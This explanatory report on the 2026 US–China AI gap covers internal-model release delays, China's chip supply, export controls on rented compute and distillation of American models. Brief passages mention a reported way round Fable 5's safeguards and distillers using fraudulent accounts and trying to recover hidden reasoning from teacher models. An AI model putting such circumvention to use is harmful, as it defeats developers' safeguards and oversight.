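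| 30 days | 4.8 to 5.7 months | 6.8 to 7.8 months |
| 42 days | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.4 to 7.4 months |
| 90 days | 2.8 to 3.7 months | 4.9 to 5.8 months |

If Moonshot releases its models as quickly as Lambert thinks Z.ai does, K3 was about six months behind, or about eight assuming the longer American delay. If Moonshot holds its models for three months before releasing them, the published gap may be too large.

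The American delay is also uncertain, because it comes from an Anthropic model. K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the correction should use OpenAI's delay for those models. But scaling01 points out that nobody outside the companies knows when the other American models became available internally. Using Anthropic's 42 days instead assumes that the two companies work at a similar pace, and that Anthropic took about as long to release an unusually worrying model as it takes to release an ordinary one.

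Some other documents put an upper limit on the delay. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026 and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Anthropic can't have finished training the model before its data ended, so it had the finished version for at most three months before release. The real delay could have been much shorter.

Chinese delays may be getting longer. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, only subscribers to its coding plan could use it, and the weights were due two weeks later. Z.ai also said that selected security partners would test the model before wider access. The follower's delay for this model therefore depends on which date counts as the release. In November, Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had pushed back its release calendar because it had less access to advanced chips. This would add to the delay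 in the formula if Z.ai lacked chips to serve customers, but not if the shortage slowed training, because then there would be no finished model waiting. It is unclear from the report which kind of shortage this was.

### What reveals internal models

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. A better grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The part of that exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in any arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ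 is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Nine outside mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, verified and published a simplified proof, and credited the result to an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The result is good evidence that in May OpenAI had a model with abilities that no public model had yet shown. But OpenAI's announcement didn't include the model's name or its scores on general benchmarks, so outsiders can't place it on the ECI or estimate how many months ahead it was. OpenAI didn't say that it was an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on 9 July. If it was, OpenAI had it for at least 50 days before release.

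Restricted releases are more useful for estimating the gap because they often come with test results. Mythos Preview had a full system card even though few people could use it. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic now releases the same weights both as Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. Tests of Fable 5.1 alone can therefore understate the model's ability.

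Developers have also disclosed a few models they never intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described one such model, Model 2, in its August risk report. The correction formula can't be applied to Model 2 because it has no release date. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which suggests a modest improvement. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't plan to release, so an unreleased model isn't in itself a sign of a large hidden lead.

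Even these disclosures are out of date when they appear. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covered the period only to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At the pace of 2026, a developer could have another model in use within a month.

The most striking recent disclosure about unreleased models gave outsiders unusually little information. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had exposed mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods now in use online. Each company made its discoveries independently of the other. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government about the discoveries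 and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Without those dates, the statement can't show how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The companies made the discoveries "in recent months", so some of the models involved may have been released since. The companies are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests they don't think the danger is limited to unreleased models.

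Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details for others to check. Developers have good reason to keep a discovery secret when it threatens real systems, so outsiders may learn least about the most capable internal models.

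Government pressure could reduce disclosure further. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

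### The models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 because of American export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The government had not ordered Anthropic to cut off everyone, but it disabled both models for all customers the same day. It couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the same account of the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

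The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos 5 came back only for selected organisations.

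The withdrawal hardly affects a backward-looking gap, which uses a model's original release date, but it would badly distort a comparison of the models on sale on a given day. In mid-June, such a comparison would have left out Fable 5, although Anthropic was no less capable than a week earlier.

Government requests can also lengthen the delay before the leader releases a model. In late June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Sobhan says that officials had asked the company to limit the launch. The wider launch came about two weeks later. In July, scaling01 argued that legal uncertainty was leading American companies to hold back their best models, and that China would not have seemed to catch up if Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had been public. Both models came out in the following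 months, which supports the argument but doesn't prove that either was finished in July.

### Whether China could have a much stronger secret model

Chinese developers have internal models too. MiniMax, for example, was already developing M4.1 when it launched M4. It is much harder to know whether a Chinese company or the state is hiding a model that matches the best American ones.

Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks a secret model is more likely than people assume. In July, she gave a 45% chance that, once a Chinese developer builds a model comparable to Mythos, the state will keep the full version to itself. China has hidden strategic projects before. It kept its early nuclear weapons and satellite programme highly classified, and under Mao it built industrial cities in the remote west to hide them from American and Soviet spies. Zhang argues that a model is in many ways easier to hide than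 a factory. Nobody has a reliable estimate of China's computing power, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

Chinese officials have discussed measures that would help keep a model secret. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the limits on overseas access they were considering in July could also cover unreleased models. One source said officials had also talked about making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the measures would ever take effect.

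Zhang's colleagues are more sceptical. Jordan Schneider, also of ChinaTalk, put the chance of the state keeping such a model at 15%, and two others said 20% and 10%. Schneider thinks Xi Jinping learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on to produce such breakthroughs. He also notes that the leading Chinese developers need income to pay for research and training. All these odds are about what would happen to a future model, not whether a secret one already exists.

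Schneider thinks a staged release is much more likely, at 65%, with access limited first to ministries and then to trusted companies. Even that would affect the correction, because a Chinese delay of several months could cancel out the American one. Comparisons of public models might then make the American lead look too large.

China's shortage of chips is a strong argument against it having a secret model that is far ahead. Qian, who thinks fear of a Chinese "secret advantage" helps keep Americans anxious, argues that China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory, and that abundant electricity can't make up for a shortage of them. A secret project would have to take chips from Chinese AI companies or use a stock that outsiders have missed. Taking chips from the companies would probably slow improvement in their public models. But a slowdown wouldn't prove there was a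 secret project, since tighter export controls would have the same effect.

Staffing is a weaker obstacle. Zhang concedes that China has a limited number of star researchers, who know each other well and have often worked abroad, so colleagues would probably notice if several disappeared into a government laboratory. Qian says that AI talent moves only from China to the United States, and that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. People who leave can reveal what their old employers are doing. But researchers who have spent years in America would know little about a new secret project in China, and the state could restrict travel for anyone who knew about it.

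Commercial pressure probably does more to get models released. Z.ai's share price depends partly on public test scores, as Lambert notes, so keeping its best model secret for long would be expensive. The pressure is weaker on DeepSeek, which is privately held, and would not apply to a state-funded project.

Public remarks suggest that China was behind in mid-2026. In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang said that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year, which implies that he knew of none then. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared Mythos as a possible cyber weapon and resented being denied access to it. Officials with a secret equivalent might still fear the American model and would have good reason not to mention their own, so their reaction is only modest evidence.

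The size of the gap is better evidence. For Chinese developers to have been level with American ones when K3 came out, their release delay would have had to equal the published gap plus the American delay. With an American delay of 42 days, that comes to 175 to 203 days, or about six months, whereas Lambert suggests a delay of only days for Z.ai. A hidden Chinese model a month or two ahead of the public ones is plausible. One that matched the best American internal models would require a much longer delay, or a separate project with enough chips and researchers to overtake every Chinese company.

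## Estimating chips and computing power

Computing power limits how large a model Chinese developers can train, in public or in secret. China's total supply of computing power is much harder to estimate than the amount used to train a single model, because some chips are smuggled and others are rented abroad.

### The training compute of one model

For most language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens in the training data (D):

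C ≈ 6 × N × D

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. To process one token, a model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters.

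DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴. The difference probably comes from operations the formula leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

The other main method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. DeepSeek's technical report gives about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the main part of V3's training. An H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chips could have done at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ in that time. They must have run at about 35% of their peak to match the formula's estimate, which is within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. But much of the arithmetic in V3's training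 used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Using that peak and still assuming 35% would double the estimate. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess like this.

OpenAI and xAI did not publish the size of GPT-5 and Grok 4 or how much data they were trained on. For such models, Epoch bases its estimates on plausible ranges for details like the number of chips and the length of training, or works backwards from benchmark scores. It labels its estimates "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of about 31), and expects the true value to fall within these bounds 90% of the time.

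| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Label | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 4.2 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

The range of estimates for GPT-5's compute is so wide that its lower end is below the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Compute is also a poor guide to ability. By the central estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scores lower on the ECI. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth as much as GPT-4 and scores 19 points higher, because developers learned to get much more out of each operation in the two and a half years between the two models.

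Good estimates for 2026 models are scarce because the formula requires a model's active parameters and amount of training data, not just its total size. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, names several Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4, but gives neither figure for them. MiniMax M4's active parameter count, 66 billion, is public. If MiniMax trained it on two to three times as much text as V3, the formula gives 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four to five times V3's total. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls, M4 would have needed about 250 trillion training tokens. That is very unlikely, since it is 17 times as many as V3 used.

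Such a calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises on problems. Epoch's figure for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, is 4.0 × 10²⁴, nearly a fifth higher than V3's. This stage may account for a much larger share of newer models' compute.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million covered

In its V3 report, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours cover the main training run, training to handle longer texts and a short final stage. The figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the 2,048 chips used. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025.

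The rival estimates are hundreds of times larger. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that 50,000 such chips would cost about $1 billion. He was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had a reason to stress how many American chips DeepSeek had.

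These estimates are compatible with DeepSeek's figure, which is the price of one successful run. The billions would pay for the equipment behind all of the company's work over several years. DeepSeek's chip-hours fit its model's size and data, so $5.6 million is believable for that run. The figure of 50,000 chips is more doubtful because DeepSeek has never confirmed it.

### China's stock of chips

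Analysts total different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. This unit suits training better than inference (running a finished model for users), which depends more on memory speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference.

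ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table compares ChinaTalk's figures with those of Epoch AI, whose smuggling estimate comes from its *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source of chips, to the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
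| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | About 1.2 million, together with domestic chips |
| Domestic production | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | Included above |
| Smuggling | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | No estimate |

The two estimates are close on legal imports and domestic chips partly because ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch. ChinaTalk's combined total of nearly 1.4 million includes about 204,000 H100-equivalents from nine smaller Chinese chip designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head. Epoch's count of Chinese-owned chips covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, which probably explains most of the difference. The import figures are the most certain because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales.

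Domestic production has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Together they would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, more than all the Ascends that ChinaTalk counted up to 2025. Legal imports could have grown too, because in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever cleared for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports to make its companies buy domestic chips. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

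Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments or by journalists, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle. The first method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, but its result depends even more on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that the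 authorities and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing power is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of the number of smuggled chips is only 23% higher, so most of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each with about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Both estimates draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so they aren't fully independent. They also change quickly with the news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

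Trade records provide a separate check on chip estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled on this one route.

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk added up the capacity of known data centres, mostly in South-East Asia, that serve Chinese companies, then scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million.

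Other analysts estimate what share of Chinese firms' computing power is rented. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts it at nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing another fifth. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%. These shares differ partly because the analysts disagree about the total, and the think tank's and Hutong's figures are also more recent.

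Chinese developers appear able to use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubted this because data takes time to travel to and from China. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

The total has had two rough checks. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader commenting on the article cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if he meant 8-bit. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China, which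 fits the 16-bit reading fairly well. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is within a factor of ten of the true number.

### American and Chinese shares of world compute

China's share can be 5%, 10% or 14%, depending on which chips count as Chinese.

| What is counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies own, excluding smuggled ones (end of 2025) | Just over 5% | Over 70% for five large companies alone |
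| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | About 10% | 72% |
| Chips that companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones (end of 2025) | About 14% | No estimate |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The second row is Epoch's newest estimate, from October 2026, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. The third row is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million divided by the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The second row is best for comparing what each country has on its own soil, and it gives the United States about seven times as much as China. The third is more relevant to what Chinese developers could train before November 2026.

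These shares are for past dates, and the world's stock of chips is growing fast. The new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia alone is expected to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's total stock at the end of 2025. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so the share of the world's chips located in China is probably falling.

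The number of chips in one place also matters, because the chips in one training run have to work closely together. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### One Ascend 950DT against one Nvidia Rubin

The Ascend 950DT is Huawei's best chip, due in the last quarter of 2026. Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation. The computing speeds and memory figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and the link speeds come from Epoch AI. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

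| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 35 petaflops (50 for inference) |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s |
| Link to other chips, each direction | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend, but it has twice as much memory and about five times the bandwidth. The Ascend is therefore closer to Rubin in inference than in training. Tom's Hardware gives link speeds of 2 TB/s for Huawei and 2.6 TB/s for Nvidia. The Huawei figure is twice Epoch's, presumably because it counts both directions. Counted the same way, Nvidia's would be 3.6 TB/s, so 2.6 looks like an error.

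Huawei can't make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, because Nvidia also makes about four times as many. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and more than a quarter use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips this year, and only about a fifth of the HBM3-generation memory from CXMT, China's main producer, is usable, according to Hindustan Times. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even under Epoch's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

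Huawei is most competitive in networking. On paper, 1,260 of its chips match one rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips, and Huawei plans to sell systems that connect 8,192. But every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while messages between distant chips in Huawei's system share links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows the system.

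**Software.** Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites unnamed sources who say DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 turns out to be a frontier model trained mainly on Ascends, it will be the best evidence so far that Huawei's software is good enough to train one.

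China matches or beats the United States in access to energy, so it can more easily power large numbers of less efficient chips, if it can get them.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but didn't expressly mention computing sold as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that such services weren't covered because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

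On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that closes this route, and it took effect three days later. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide advanced American chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

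A Chinese company could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 below this limit. Training it would take 2.788 million chip-hours, or about five months on 750 chips. At the same efficiency, those chips would take 13 years to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model, so small projects are practical under the rule but frontier training is not.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The limit's effect will depend heavily on these decisions.

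Moonshot appears to be among the companies most exposed to a loss of overseas computing power. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Information reported, and it has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe.

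Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed the model, so the rule isn't the only cause. The source also said that Z.ai had hoped to complete training by the end of the year, which suggests that the model isn't already finished and waiting for chips to serve it.

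Larger companies have given similar warnings in public. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so they can probably wait longer than Moonshot or Z.ai. The rule is only a few weeks old, and all these effects are still forecasts by people whose companies would like it relaxed.

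Some Chinese companies are trying to get around the restrictions by looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local companies with no obvious ties to China. Middlemen may also be able to lease chips for them in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. It would be difficult to find a cluster large enough to train a frontier model in these ways.

### Whether controls slow China or speed up its chip industry

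Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in the industry argue that tighter export controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Anthropic and many China hawks in Washington argue that the United States should use its lead in compute while AI is beginning to speed up its own development. Both companies have a financial interest in the policy, since Nvidia would earn more under looser controls and tighter ones would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

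U.S. chip controls can slow China's AI developers and help its chipmakers at the same time. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), expects both effects because Chinese chipmakers now have "the whole Chinese market". Chinese analysts interviewed in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, also accept that controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power while demand for cheap AI services speeds up the move to domestic chips. The remaining disagreement is about whether the gains to China's chip industry will eventually outweigh its AI developers' loss of chips.

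The best argument that export controls might help Huawei is about software. Developers who have to use its Ascend chips find faults in CANN, the software that runs on them, and Huawei can then fix those faults and design better chips. Controls can't easily stop this, and they give developers more reason to use Ascends. But China's refusal to import H200s suggests that Beijing would push its companies towards domestic chips even if the United States sold more. And money from a larger home market won't quickly solve Huawei's shortage of memory or give its manufacturer the advanced machines it can't buy.

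Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use at home and abroad:

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rental through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

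If Huang is entirely right that strict controls would turn slow growth in Chinese chip production into fast growth, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Before then, strict controls would give the United States a much larger lead, 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 times under looser controls. On these numbers, the case for looser controls has to rest on what happens after 2030, or on benefits other than the size of the lead, such as Nvidia's revenue and less risk of Chinese retaliation. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

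## Establishing how much was learned from American models

Export controls restrict chips, but Chinese developers can still benefit from American computing power by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by The Korea Times, says the United States seems to be discovering that the outputs of frontier AI can also be a form of technology transfer. A developer that depends on the leader's outputs, unlike one that can build such models by itself, might stay a few months behind for years without being able to pass the leader, and would slow down if the leader cut off access.

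The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, thinks Chinese developers depend on American models. He argued in an April memo that abilities gained by distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also said the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

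### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

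A teacher model can also grade a student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Ordinary software can check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't judge the quality of a business report, so developers often have a strong model grade the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. Because the student learns from its own attempts and the teacher's grades, its training data may contain no text written by the teacher, which probably makes the teacher's influence harder to detect in the finished model. A teacher can also write the practice tasks.

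Distillation is harder when developers hide the teacher model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a student model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone. American developers therefore hide most of this text. Distillers have tried to recover it, or have prompted the teacher model to write a plausible line of reasoning for an answer it has already given. The second method produces usable training data, but the reasoning may differ from the steps the model originally took.

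Distillation doesn't necessarily keep a follower behind. A model trained only to imitate another can't learn to do what the original can't. But if it is then trained on tasks that a computer can check, it can become better than the original at those tasks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

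The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger than February's. The table compares them, using figures from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
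| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to two senators. According to Tom's Hardware, the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. The two accusations cover overlapping periods, so their figures can't be added together. Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, so at most about 93 million could have taken place in July. The rest of the increase must come from late June, or from earlier traffic that Anthropic had not yet linked to Alibaba.

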